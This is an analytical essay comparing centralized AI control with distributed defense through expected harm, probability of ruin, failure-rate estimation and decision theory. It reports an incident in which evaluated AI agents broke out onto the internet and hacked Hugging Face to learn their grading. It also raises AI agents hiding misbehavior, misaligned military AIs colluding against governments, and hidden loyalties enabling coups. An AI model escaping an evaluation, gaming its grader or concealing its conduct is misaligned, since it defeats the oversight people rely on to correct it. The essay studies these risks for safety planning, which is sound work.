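# Expected Harm, Variance or Probability of Ruin: How to Compare Centralized AI Control with Distributed Defense

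## The two arrangements and the quantities needed to compare them

Centralized control and distributed defense are two broad strategies for limiting the harm that advanced AI systems could do. Under centralized control, one authority, such as a government agency, an international body or a company, holds the most dangerous AI capabilities or decides who may use them. Under distributed defense, many separate actors hold AI capabilities and use them to protect themselves and each other. The capabilities in question include finding and exploiting unknown flaws in software and helping someone build a biological weapon.

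The two strategies tend to fail differently. A single authority may go decades without a serious breach and then lose everything at once. Among many defenders, at least one is nearly always in trouble, but the damage is usually local and repairable. Which strategy is safer depends partly on two facts, how often each kind of failure happens and how much it destroys. It also depends on how one weighs a rare total loss against frequent small ones, and people who agree on every probability can still disagree about that.

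### Centralized control

The best-known argument for central control comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far the balls have been white (beneficial) or some shade of gray (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Nuclear weapons were not a black ball, because a bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to produce. But suppose a bomb had needed only glass, metal and a battery. Nearly everyone could then have built one, and the few people who wanted to use one could have destroyed city after city. Bostrom leaves open whether the urn holds a black ball, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it does not. If it does, he argues, only much stronger preventive policing and global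 governance could keep civilization safe.

That argument is about technology in general, but there are more specific designs for AI. One of the most detailed comes from the research organization Forethought. Its *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes that a coalition of democratic countries build AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do all economically useful human work more cheaply than people) and ban the training of frontier models anywhere else in their territories. The United States would hold 52% of the votes, but major decisions would also need the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members. The leaders of every founding member could shut down the data centers. The model's weights, the learned numbers needed to run a copy, would stay encrypted and split among the founders. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*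 (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) covers a purely national version. It works through a scenario where the US government takes over AGI development, without taking a position on whether it should.

Milder forms of centralized control already exist, though they are still far from a monopoly. In April 2026 Anthropic released its Mythos model, which is unusually good at finding software flaws, only to selected companies so that they could fix their own systems first. In June the US government ordered federal screening of some frontier models before release. Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) objects to both as steps toward centralization.

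Centralized control could fail if, for example, an agency kept the only AI system able to break into almost any computer in the world, and an employee copied the weights and sold them. The buyer would then have a weapon that nobody outside the agency could match, because the agency's job was to keep everyone else from having one.

Theft is only one way for this to happen. Outsiders could capture the agency by gaining influence over the people who run it. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) points out that a central institution may make lobbying cheaper, since there is only one place to lobby. Its subject is international regulators rather than holders of AI systems, but the same point applies here. The agency's own leaders could also abuse the systems they hold. This is the main concern in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western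 AGI Project?* (2024), which argues that a single project would have no rivals with comparable systems, and fewer outside experts able to notice if someone had secretly made its systems loyal to a small group. At the extreme, that group could take power and keep it.

Central holders have lost control of what they held before, though not on this scale. The US National Security Agency built a hacking tool around a flaw in Microsoft Windows. According to Fortune's *The Wannacry Cyber Attack Puts NSA Hacking Back Into Focus* (2017), a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers obtained the tool and published it, and in May 2017 the WannaCry attack used the same flaw to infect computers in at least 150 countries. US officials did not confirm the agency's link to the attack. In a smaller breach, members of a private online forum got into Anthropic's Mythos model on the day it was announced, according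 to Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026). Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, reported that one of them worked for an Anthropic contractor and that the group guessed where the model was. A security executive told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people probably had legitimate access across the 40 or so approved companies, so a leak was close to inevitable. The intruders used the model but reportedly launched no cyberattacks with it, and there is no report that they took the weights. Both episodes are evidence that one holder's secrecy can fail, but not that such a failure leads to total loss.

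### Distributed defense

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, wrote one of the best-known statements of the distributed strategy, which he calls d/acc, short for "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration". In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) proposes speeding up technologies that help defenders more than attackers, and choosing ones that do not require handing power to a central authority. He imagines a pandemic in 2042. A software update lets pocket air testers detect the new virus, any modern medical facility can make the vaccine from open instructions, and good ventilation has already cut transmission. About 60% of people wear a mask when the tester beeps and stay home when they test positive, which is enough for the disease to die away in two months.

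Buterin also argues that centralized control is often the source of the risk. When a single body makes judgments for everyone, its mistakes affect everyone. His examples are from Covid and include the World Health Organization's long delay in acknowledging that the virus was airborne.

For cybersecurity, the Stimson Center wants money and attention to go into patching software faster and making systems harder to break. It reasons that open models, which anyone can download, trail the best closed ones by only six to nine months. On that estimate, restricting access to the best models would delay the spread of their capabilities by less than a year. The technologist Ramez Naam (2026), in *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer*, adds that the people who run websites and infrastructure cannot secure them without capable AI of their own.

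Under distributed defense, each of twenty hospitals might run its own computer systems and its own AI tools to guard them. Suppose that in March an intruder gets into one hospital through a badly configured firewall. The hospital cancels appointments for two days, restores its records from backup and tells the other nineteen what to fix. In June an intruder gets into another hospital through a different flaw. This is a *bounded failure*, because the damage at each hospital is limited and the staff can undo most of it.

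The case for distributed defense depends heavily on failures being bounded, and not all of its supporters deny this. Naam said he would change his mind if he believed that an AI model by itself could pose a material risk of extinction. Bostrom's hypothetical world in which nuclear bombs are easy to make carries that kind of risk. Having twenty well-run hospitals doesn't help if a lapse at any one of them can destroy the country. Some of the disagreement between the two camps is therefore about whether small failures stay small, rather than about attitudes to risk.

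Few actual proposals are purely centralized or purely distributed. Forethought's international project would have a monopoly on AGI but divide the keys among several governments. Buterin favors a distributed system, but in an emergency he would accept a central control that stops industrial AI chips from working unless three international bodies sign off every week. The two pure types are still worth comparing because a mixture inherits some of the failures of each.

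### Ruin and recovery

*Ruin* is a total loss from which there is no recovery. The word comes from gambling and insurance. A gambler who loses all his money has nothing left to bet, so he cannot win it back as he might after losing only half. Mathematicians call this an absorbing state, meaning that the probability of leaving it is zero.

Extinction is the obvious form of ruin for a whole civilization. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) adds two more. One is a collapse that people survive but can never rebuild from. The other is permanent disempowerment, in which humanity loses its influence over the long-term future and every realistic means of regaining it, possibly while remaining prosperous. A disaster of any size falls outside these categories if people survive, enough of civilization can be restored, and people keep or can regain a real say in what happens.

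The size of a harm therefore doesn't determine whether it is permanent. Bostrom counts the death of 15% of the world's population as "devastation", along with a fall of more than half in world economic output lasting over a decade. Either would be worse than any war in history but need not be ruin. A bloodless coup by the managers of a central AI project, by contrast, could be ruin if nobody could ever reverse it.

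### Losses as a probability distribution

Nobody knows in advance how large the losses will be under either arrangement in a given year. At most, we can have a *probability distribution of losses*, which is a list of every possible loss over some period, including no loss, each with a probability. The probabilities add up to 1.

Two numbers are commonly used to summarize such a list. The *expected value* is each possible loss multiplied by its probability, then summed. If the possible losses are x₁, x₂ and so on, with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, then

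E = p₁x₁ + p₂x₂ + …

It is the average loss over a very large number of repetitions, and it may be a loss that never actually happens in any of them. The *variance* measures how widely the losses scatter around that average:

Var = p₁(x₁ − E)² + p₂(x₂ − E)² + …

Because of the squaring, variance comes out in squared units. Its square root, the *standard deviation*, is back in the original ones.

A shopkeeper can choose among three contracts. The first costs exactly $5 a year. The second costs either $10 or nothing each year, depending on a coin toss. The third has a 1% chance each year of costing $500 and otherwise costs nothing. All three have an expected cost of $5 a year, but their standard deviations are zero, $5 and nearly $50.

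The $500 bill lies in the *tail* of its distribution, the region of rare and very large losses. The analyst has to choose where the tail begins, because there is no natural cutoff. Tails are also hard to learn about from experience. A shopkeeper who signs the 1% contract has about an 82% chance of going twenty years without paying anything, and might reasonably but wrongly conclude that the contract is free.

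With many defenders there is a further matter, which is whether their failures are connected. Two failures are *independent* if learning that one has happened does not change the probability of the other. The probabilities then multiply: if each of two hospitals has a 10% chance of a breach this year, the chance that both have one is 1%. A *common cause* is a single event that makes several defenders fail together, and it can push that 1% up as far as 10%. WannaCry was one. The National Audit Office, which scrutinizes public spending in Britain, found in 2017 that it had affected at least 81 of the 236 trusts that run hospitals and other services in England's National Health Service. The infected organizations all shared the same vulnerability. Individual trusts had suffered attacks before, one at a time, which is the pattern that independence would lead one to expect. (Even so, WannaCry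 was a bounded failure. Four days after it struck, only two hospitals were still diverting patients.)

### The 20-site example

A small numerical comparison is enough to try out every rule for ranking two sets of possible losses. In it, 100 points represent everything at stake.

| | Centralized control | Distributed defense |
|---|---|---|
| Units that can fail | 1 authority | 20 sites |
| Chance that a unit fails in a year | 0.1% | 10% |
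| Loss from one failure | 100 points | 0.1 point |
| Afterwards | Ruin | The site recovers and faces the same chance next year |

The numbers are invented, so no ranking based on them is evidence for either arrangement. They do reflect the dispute, in which one arrangement risks a rare total loss and the other frequent small losses.

Three assumptions in the table are questionable. The first is that the twenty sites fail independently, which keeps the arithmetic simple but must be dropped once the comparison includes common causes of failure. The second is that every failure of the central authority is ruin, although the NSA and Mythos cases show that some are not. The third is that distributed defense cannot end in ruin, since most of the 100 points would survive even if all twenty sites failed in the same year. Bostrom would reject this third assumption for any technology resembling his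 easy bombs.

Giving ruin a score of 100 is also somewhat odd, because it treats ruin as just the sum of a thousand site failures. Some measures treat ruin this way, and others exist because people object to doing so.

The comparison has four steps. The first is to estimate the failures, replacing invented figures with defensible ones. This is hard to do. When Forethought asked whether a single Western AGI project would be better than several, it called the answer "very unclear" and leaned tentatively against a single project because of the concentration of power. The second step is to apply each measure to the same figures. The third is to vary the inputs, for example by making the central authority ten times as likely to fail or letting one site's breach spread to the rest, and see whether the ranking changes. The fourth is to decide, which is easy if the measures agree.

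## Estimating how each arrangement fails, and how often

Three kinds of evidence might replace the invented 0.1% and 10% in the 20-site example. *Observations* record what has happened, such as auditors' count of the hospital trusts that WannaCry reached. *Forecasts* are probabilities that a person or panel has put on something that has not happened. *Judgments* give a direction but no number, such as the belief that one AI project would be harder to rob than five. Breaches at individual sites have been observed many times, but only forecasts and judgments are available for a loss of everything at once.

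### How a central authority could fail

In a Forethought analysis, Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson compared a single Western AGI project with several by looking at how hard developers would race, how easily someone could steal the weights, and how much power would end up in one place.

A developer in a race has reasons to skimp on safety work and to keep going when it ought to pause. A single project would have no Western rivals, but this might improve safety only modestly, because governments could also slow several projects down by regulating them, and rivals have some reasons to check each other's systems for faults and to publish safety research that makes them look responsible. A single project could either ease or worsen the race with China. Pooling all Western computing power might give the United States a longer lead, which it could later use to slow down. But China might merge its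 own projects in response, or blockade Taiwan to cut off the supply of chips. And if politicians had justified the project as a way to beat China, they would find it hard to pause.

Forethought expects a single project's weights to be harder to steal, because the project would have fewer security systems to attack and better access to government protection. Some weak points, such as staff and buildings, grow with the total size of the effort, however many projects share it. Forethought also expects thieves to want the weights more, so they would try harder and might start earlier. It does not know which effect is larger.

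Suppose that attackers have a 30% chance of robbing the single project over some period. If there are three projects and their defenses fail independently, each must reduce its own risk to about 11% to keep the chance of at least one theft at 30%. At 15% each, the chance of at least one theft is 39%. Three projects are therefore as secure as one only if being a smaller target cuts each project's risk by nearly two-thirds. This comparison treats every theft as equally bad, but a thief who robs one of three projects still faces two others with comparable systems.

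Forethought is more confident that a single project would concentrate power. Without competitors to lose customers to, the project would have little commercial reason to sell its best systems, so everyone else would have worse AI than they would otherwise. It would also work more closely with the government, because a president could give more attention to one project than to each of five. Rules could offset some of this, for example by letting many companies adapt the project's models and sell access to them, but a project that had become powerful enough could ignore the rules.

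Hadshar and Davidson's verdict that centralizing is "probably net bad" is a judgment, because they did not model the trade-off between risks. They put the chance of doom from misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend, below 10%. A reader who puts it at 50% and thinks a single project would lower it could agree with them about the risks of concentrated power and still want the single project.

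*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) names three things that would help a small group running such a project take over the country: AI workers loyal only to an institution's leaders, hidden loyalties that nobody else can easily detect, and exclusive access to the abilities a coup requires. All three reduce the number of people whose cooperation the plotters need.

The military case is the clearest. Orders in an army pass down through many officers, who must normally obey but have a little room to question an order, delay it, or refuse it if it is plainly illegal. Torges (2026), in *Single points of failure in military AI command*, argues that automation removes this room. Automation has started at the bottom, where one crewed aircraft directs several autonomous drones in place of human wingmen. Next, a lead drone takes a general objective and works out the orders for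 the rest of the swarm. If armies keep replacing people layer by layer, eventually the only human left is at the top. A hacker, a commander who wanted to stage a coup, or a misaligned AI system would then have to control only that point.

Torges gives no probabilities, but a simple example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose an illegal order has to pass through ten officers, and each has an even chance of passing it on. If they decide independently, the order gets through about 0.1% of the time. If software that always obeys replaces nine of them, it gets through 50% of the time. The true change would be smaller, because real officers watch what their colleagues do and so don't decide independently. But a failure rate that was accurate for an organization of people could still be badly wrong after the organization is automated.

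Nuclear-armed states have had a similar problem for decades, and Torges draws on their solutions. These states authenticate orders so that forged ones have no effect, limit how much of the force any single point can reach, and require more than one person to agree to some decisions. Torges expects commanders to welcome the first two measures, which protect their own control, and to resist the last, which restricts it. If that is right, a central authority is likely to be better protected against outsiders than against its own leaders.

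In *Paths to extreme power concentration*, the pseudonymous nonplus (2026) estimated a chance of about 23% that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future. The estimate assumes that superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, arrives this century and that researchers solve the alignment problem, so that AI systems reliably do what the people in control of them intend. Nonplus combined gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs were more detailed gut estimates, and the ranges around the result are wide.

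Someone who thinks there is a 50% chance that both conditions hold should therefore count only about 12 percentage points from this source. Otherwise, either AI never becomes that powerful, or it does and nobody controls it, which could be a different kind of ruin.

The 23% is also not the failure rate of centralized control. The two largest routes in the forecast are an autocracy overtaking the democracies in AI and an elected head of government allying with a leading AI company. An autocracy could get ahead whether or not the West centralizes, and some people want a single Western project to prevent that. The alliance between a leader and a company is much closer to how a national project could fail. Routes led by the head of an AI company come to only about 8%, mainly because, as nonplus argues, the company's government could see what was happening and has the means to stop it. That is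 some reason to keep the government and the leading company apart, which is hard once the government owns the project.

### How many defenders could fail

Under distributed defense, we need to estimate how often a small failure turns into a very large one. Nick Bostrom's easy bombs are the extreme case, because one person is enough to cause a catastrophe. He uses the term "apocalyptic residual" for the few people who would destroy civilization even if they would suffer greatly themselves. If a million people can build such a bomb and each has a one-in-a-million chance of using it in a given year, the chance that somebody does is 63% a year. If only a thousand people can build one and each is just as likely to use it, the chance falls to 0.1%.

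A common objection to Forethought's verdict applies Bostrom's urn to AI projects. Each project that builds an AGI draws a ball, and some of the balls are misaligned systems. If each draw has a 5% chance of producing a misaligned AGI, five independent projects have a 23% chance of producing at least one. Anyone who thinks one misaligned system is enough to cause a catastrophe should want as few draws as possible, and should want each project carefully inspected before it draws.

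Whether a single misaligned system is enough to cause ruin depends on how well the others can contain it. If a monopoly's misaligned AGI always leads to ruin, because nothing else is strong enough to stop it, then one project carries a 5% chance of ruin. Five projects carry a lower chance only if the other systems contain the misaligned one more than about 78% of the time. People who think that attack is much easier than defense will find 78% far too optimistic. They point out that humans are fragile, that threats against a few people can be enough to gain control, and that preventing every attack is harder than succeeding with one. Those who disagree fear a misaligned monopoly more than a misaligned system surrounded by powerful, well-behaved ones.

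The five draws may not be independent either. If all the projects use similar training methods, their systems will tend to be good or bad together. This lowers the chance of at least one bad system from 23% toward 5%, but if one system is bad, there may be no good system to contain it.

One good project might also rescue the rest by finding and sharing a way to align powerful systems, or by producing evidence of danger so clear that every other developer takes more care. With only one project, there is only one chance of finding such a method. But sharing it would require a company to give valuable secrets to its competitors, which companies seldom do.

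Buterin accepts that AI may be unusually dangerous and proposes improving the odds of containment. The Center for AI Safety's *Defensive Accelerationism* lists the defenses he wants to build: cybersecurity, biosecurity, resilient physical infrastructure and a robust information ecosystem. These reduce the chance that an attempt to cause a catastrophe succeeds, but not the number of people who might try. In the five-project case, that means raising the containment rate above 78%.

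Buterin is less sure that a distributed world would stay distributed. In a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, he explained that if every developer's AI improves at the same exponential rate, the leader stays ahead by the same ratio. If the rate itself rises as the systems improve, a small lead keeps growing. And if progress comes in a sudden leap, whoever makes it first could find all the other improvements before anyone else and take over. In that case, distributed defense could end in the same ruin as centralized control, even if no government chose to centralize anything.

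In the same interview he put the chance of a terrible outcome from AI, such as extinction, at 8% or 9%. That forecast is about AI in general, so it doesn't show which arrangement is safer. He also described the opposite danger, a central organization so powerful that nobody could escape it, on Earth or beyond. He takes both dangers seriously, which is one reason his essay appealed to people who otherwise disagree about AI.

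Naam goes further and calls concentrated power the greatest risk. He thinks that competition among several companies with closed models is already much safer than a single laboratory, and that open models add to the safety. He would like people to use their AI systems to check one another's. He was born in Egypt under a dictatorship and left at three, and he notes that people from such backgrounds tend to fear the concentration of power more than its spread. He offers no probabilities, so anyone who wants to use his view in a calculation would have to supply them.

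In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), who see AI as a powerful but normal technology, give another reason to expect bounded failures. They reject the assumption that an AI agent outside human control is a catastrophe in itself, with an endless list of possible harms. They would rather identify particular dangers and build defenses against each one. They consider cyberattacks the most urgent, and also mention biological weapons and military AI. They put more faith in better control of AI agents than in better alignment, and think control can keep pace if companies and governments invest enough in it. They admit that they were too confident that AI companies would take basic precautions, and that they underestimated how quickly AI would improve at hacking.

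The incident that prompted Kapoor and Narayanan's essay is the best recent evidence about how distributed AI systems fail. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents got onto the internet during an evaluation and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to find out how OpenAI was grading them. The damage was recoverable, so the failure was bounded, and Kapoor and Narayanan think that known methods of control would have prevented it. But many copies of similar agents acted together, so the incident does not look like one hospital failing while nineteen others keep working.

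Similar AI systems could also fail together when rivals control them. Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, expects armies to increasingly depend on AI for protection against other armies' AI. Developers will probably train all these systems in much the same way. If the systems running the American and Chinese militaries were both badly misaligned, they might cooperate to disempower both governments, even if their goals differed. Two armies that seem as separate as any two organizations would then fail together. This possibility has no estimated probability, but an analyst who treats the two armies as independent implicitly assumes one very close to zero.

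### What 272 experts expected

The largest recent set of forecasts covers dangers on both sides. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 using the Delphi method. The experts answered anonymously in three rounds and gave their reasons. Between rounds, they read what the others had written and could change their answers. The method is meant to clear up misunderstandings without letting the most famous expert decide the result.

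The experts considered 24 risks from AI over the five years to late 2030. Each expert rated only risks in their own fields, so the figures for different risks come partly from different people. For each risk, they divided their probability among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or intangible damage on the scale of a civilization, such as a worldwide collapse of democracy. They did this twice, first assuming no new measures against AI risks and then assuming that governments and organizations take sensible, cost-effective ones.

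| Risk | Chance of catastrophe by 2030, no new measures | With cost-effective measures |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities in AI systems | 21.5% | 12% |
| AI-assisted weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Centralization of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competitive races between developers | 16.6% | 7% |

The average chance of catastrophe was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks if no new measures were taken, and still above 5% for all 24 if they were.

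The difference between the second and third rows is too small to show that centralized control is safer than distributed defense. The 95% intervals run from about 15% to 27.5% for weapons and cyberattacks (second row) and from about 12% to 25% for centralization of power (third row), so they mostly overlap. The rows also aren't failure rates for the two arrangements, because the categories don't match them. "Centralization of power" included rising inequality, which can happen without any central authority, and weapons could cause harm under centralized control if someone stole them from the central authority.

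A bigger problem is that the experts' estimates for *catastrophic* outcomes cover many bounded failures as well as ruin. A loss of $100 billion counts as catastrophic, but it is roughly a thousandth of annual world output, and the world would recover from it. Saeri and colleagues note that forecasting tournaments with a much stricter definition, 800 million deaths instead of one million, produced probabilities between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030. They also describe their own figures as summaries of what experts believe, and warn against treating them as measured frequencies.

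Converting estimates to yearly rates makes them comparable but hides differences like this. The table below converts three forecasts, crudely assuming that the chance is the same every year. The first comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which forecasters gave AI roughly a 3% chance of causing human extinction this century.

| Forecast | Period | Implied chance per year |
|---|---|---|
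| Human extinction from AI: 3% | This century | 0.04% |
| Fewer than 25 people control the future: 23% | None given; 2100 assumed here | 0.35% |
| Catastrophe from centralized power: 18% | Five years | 3.9% |

The highest rate is about a hundred times the lowest. The three forecasts don't support the invented 0.1%, even though it lies between these rates, because they are about different events and none is about the failure of a central authority. Spreading the 23% evenly over the years is especially doubtful, because if a small group does seize control of the future, it will probably do so around the time superintelligence arrives, and the risk in most other years will be much smaller.

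### Why nobody can measure the rare failure by counting

Suppose a central authority has run for ten years without a failure. How strong is that record as evidence that the system is safe?

Let p be the chance of failure in any one year, and suppose that it never changes and that the years are independent. The chance of n years in a row without a failure is then (1 − p)ⁿ. A high p would make a clean record very unlikely, so a clean record is evidence against a high p. The usual convention is to rule out any value that would have given a clean record less than a 5% chance. The highest value left is the one for which

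(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

When p is small, the solution is close to p = 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. It gives a 95% upper bound, the highest rate consistent with the record at that confidence level, and the true rate may be far lower.

| Years without a failure | Highest yearly rate not ruled out |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
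| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

So the director has shown that the authority fails less often than about once every four years. Showing that the rate is no higher than 0.1% a year would take about 3,000 years without a failure.

Nuclear weapons are a real example. The world has gone about 80 years without a nuclear war, which rules out rates above roughly 4% a year. But at a rate just below that, the chance of avoiding one for the next 80 years would be only about one in twenty. So we can't tell from the record whether the world has been fairly safe or very lucky.

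The calculation also assumes that the danger stays constant over the whole period, but with AI it changes. An agency's success in guarding its 2026 models is weak evidence that it can guard the far more capable models of 2036, which more people will want to steal. And if ruin means extinction, nobody would survive to record it, so any record we can consult will show no such failure.

Engineers often make up for a short operating record by observing many similar machines at once. Three hundred similar reactors running for ten years provide 3,000 reactor-years of data. Centralized AI control would have only one central authority to observe, so its failure rate can't be estimated this way.

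Failure rates are easier to estimate for distributed defense, because twenty sites provide twenty site-years of experience every year. If each site had a 10% chance of being breached each year, there would be about 20 breaches in 200 site-years after ten years. An analyst could then conclude that the true rate was probably between 6% and 15%, which is accurate enough for most purposes.

The advantage covers only ordinary failures, though, and supporters of distributed defense have not measured how often every site fails at once. Ten years without all twenty sites failing together provide ten years of evidence about that risk, not two hundred, so its upper bound is again 26% a year. Multiplying twenty separate 10% chances gives one in a hundred billion billion, but this can't replace a measurement because it assumes that the sites fail independently, which is the point in question.

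Without a long record, analysts usually break the failure into steps. For example, a thief might have to recruit an insider, then avoid the monitoring system, and then copy the weights out of the building. If each step has a 10% chance of success, the theft has a 0.1% chance. This approach is useful because security teams can test each step separately by hiring people to try it. But the second 10% has to be the chance of avoiding the monitoring once the thief has recruited an insider. If the likeliest insider is the person who runs the monitoring, that chance is close to 100%, and the chance of theft rises to about 1%. The analyst may also have left out a route altogether, and for very small probabilities this risk can matter more than everything in the calculation.

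Small failures may also help to predict large ones. Kapoor and Narayanan defend the continuity hypothesis, which they think recent incidents support, because misbehavior by AI agents became widely known while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and bad at covering their tracks. If that pattern continues, warnings will precede any catastrophe, and the number and size of small incidents will help to estimate the chance of a big one. Others in AI safety expect agents to learn to reason covertly. If they are right, fewer reported incidents could mean that agents are safer or that they are better at hiding, and we could not tell which from the count. The hypothesis is also less helpful for a coup, because the plotters have every reason to keep it secret until it is too late to stop.

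### Comparing like with like

Because the evidence allows such a wide range of estimates, an analyst can favor either arrangement without stating anything false, simply by comparing one at its best with the other at its worst. The figures below are invented and separate from the 20-site example. They show each arrangement's yearly chance of ruin when competent people run it and when incompetent people do.

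| | Run well | Run badly |
|---|---|---|
| Centralized control | 0.01% | 1% |
| Distributed defense | 0.02% | 2% |

Bad management raises the risk of either arrangement a hundredfold, from 0.01% to 1% for centralized control and from 0.02% to 2% for distributed defense. Centralized control has half the risk of distributed defense when both are run equally well or equally badly, so the choice of arrangement matters much less than how well people run it. Supporters of each reach opposite conclusions when they compare a well-run version of their own arrangement with a badly run version of the other. Someone who imagines a careful international agency and a crowd of reckless companies finds centralized control 200 times safer, while someone who imagines well-defended hospitals and a corrupt ministry finds distributed defense 50 times safer.

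Forethought came to a similar conclusion about real AGI projects. It found much more variation between good and bad versions of each arrangement than between one project and several, and it recommends work that would help in either case, such as better security research and ways of detecting secret loyalties in AI systems. It also notes that if one arrangement would be done well, the other probably would be too, since both depend on a competent US government. A government that cannot regulate five companies is unlikely to run one enormous project well, so many comparisons between a good version of one arrangement and a bad version of the other are unrealistic.

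Even careful writers can hold the two arrangements to slightly different standards. Hadshar and Davidson assume that the government would be able and willing to secure several projects and to regulate the race between them, but when they turn to a single project, they ask what would stop it from ignoring every check on its power. Both are reasonable, but they expect more of the government in the first case than in the second, though Hadshar and Davidson do list the security and regulation of several projects among the points on which they might be wrong. Those who object that more projects mean more draws from the urn of possible inventions tend to do the reverse. They assume that a single project would examine each invention before pursuing the next, and that many projects would go as fast as they could.

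Other mismatches are harder to spot. A merged project with more computing power might reach a dangerous level of capability years before separate ones would. Comparing the two arrangements in 2030 could then mean comparing stronger AI with weaker AI, and the difference in risk would have little to do with who was in charge. It is better to compare them at the same capability and count the earlier arrival as a separate disadvantage. The comparison should also assume equally competent attackers, though a central authority may well attract more of them.

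## Comparing by expected harm

The simplest measure is expected harm. In the 20-site example, the central authority has a 0.1% chance each year of losing all 100 points, so its expected harm is 0.001 × 100 = 0.1 point a year. Under distributed defense, each of the 20 sites has a 10% chance each year of losing 0.1 point, so their combined expected harm is 20 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.2 point a year. Centralized control therefore has half the expected harm.

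Over a century the gap widens slightly, because the authority can lose everything only once. Its chance of lasting a hundred years is 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90.5%, so it has about a 9.5% chance of ruin and an expected loss of 9.5 points. The sites recover and can fail again, so their expected losses add up to 20 points.

The result depends heavily on the 100 points assigned to ruin.

| Cost of ruin | Centralized control, per year | Distributed defense, per year |
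|---|---|---|
| 100 points | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 200 points | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 1,000 points | 1.0 | 0.2 |

If ruin counts as more than 200 points of harm, distributed defense has the lower expected harm. (Over a whole century, the break-even point is about 210.) Two people can therefore agree on every probability, both rank the arrangements by expected harm, and still choose differently because one assigns ruin 100 points and the other 1,000. They disagree about how bad ruin is, though they may believe they disagree about whether to compare averages.

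These figures don't depend on whether the sites fail independently. If a common cause had a 10% chance each year of taking down all twenty at once, and they never failed otherwise, the expected harm would still be 0.2. This holds only if twenty simultaneous failures do twenty times the damage of one. Hospitals that normally take in each other's patients can't do so when all are down, so an analyst would have to enter a larger loss for that case.

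### Averaging harm and averaging utility

Which option has the better average can depend on the scale used to measure outcomes. Harm can be measured in deaths or dollars, while *utility* measures how good or bad an outcome is, all things considered. *Risk*, a chapter of lecture notes on decision theory, illustrates the difference with a choice between £100 for certain and a 20% chance of £1,000. The gamble pays £200 on average. But if someone's utility is 0 for nothing, 1 for £100 and 4 for £1,000, the gamble has an expected utility of 0.8, compared with 1 for the certain £100, so taking the £100 is the better choice.

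The same applies to deaths. Rheinberger and Treich (2016), in *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*, discuss three problems devised by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. The first has a one-in-a-million chance of killing 200 million people, the second has an even chance of killing 400, and the third will certainly kill 200. The expected number of deaths is 200 in each. Sunstein would prioritize the first because he thinks losing 200 million people is much more than a million times as bad as losing 200. He can still rank problems by an average if he averages badness instead of deaths.

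Counting harms besides deaths can also favor the gamble with the larger possible loss. The economist Thomas Schelling imagined a family of four who must fly and have a choice of four aircraft, one of them defective. If each takes a different plane, exactly one will die. If they all fly together, there is a 25% chance that all four die. The expected number of deaths is one either way, but Schelling thought they should fly together, because then nobody in the family would be left to grieve.

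The points in the 20-site example could measure deaths and dollars or lost utility. The main arguments for averaging justify it only for lost utility.

### The case for averaging

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that anyone whose preferences between gambles meet certain conditions, or axioms, chooses as if maximizing expected utility. *Risk* lists five:

- Completeness: the person can compare any two options.
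- Transitivity: someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in value, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: mixing two options with the same third possibility, in the same proportion, doesn't change which is better.
- Reduction: only the final probabilities matter, and the number of stages in a gamble doesn't.

The continuity axiom matters most for ruin because it implies that some chance of ruin is small enough to be worth accepting to avoid a hospital breach. Anyone who thinks ruin is infinitely bad must deny this.

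The usual defense of the axioms is that people who violate them can end up worse off for no reason. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A might pay a penny for each swap and end up with the original item, three pennies poorer. *Risk* points out that this trap doesn't work on someone who foresees all the offers, but a rearranged sequence still costs that person a penny.

Many people violate independence, as the economist Maurice Allais showed. An urn holds 80 red balls, 19 green and one blue. In the first choice, one lottery pays £1,000 on green or blue, and the other pays £1,200 on green only. Many people take the £1,200 lottery. In the second choice, red also pays £1,000 in both lotteries. The first lottery now pays £1,000 for certain, and many people prefer it, even though both lotteries changed in the same way. An official who would pay more to cut the chance of ruin from 0.1%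 to zero than from 10.1% to 10% is making a similar choice.

A supporter of expected utility can call these preferences irrational, or can make them consistent with the axioms by including "took a risk when a safe choice was available" in the description of the outcome. But the theory rules out fewer choices as analysts get more freedom to redescribe outcomes.

#### Harsanyi's theorem

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi extended the argument from one person to a whole society. His aggregation theorem assumes that each person's preferences satisfy the axioms, that society's ranking satisfies them too, and that society is indifferent between two options whenever every member is. It follows that society's utility is a weighted sum of individual utilities:

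W = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … (plus a constant)

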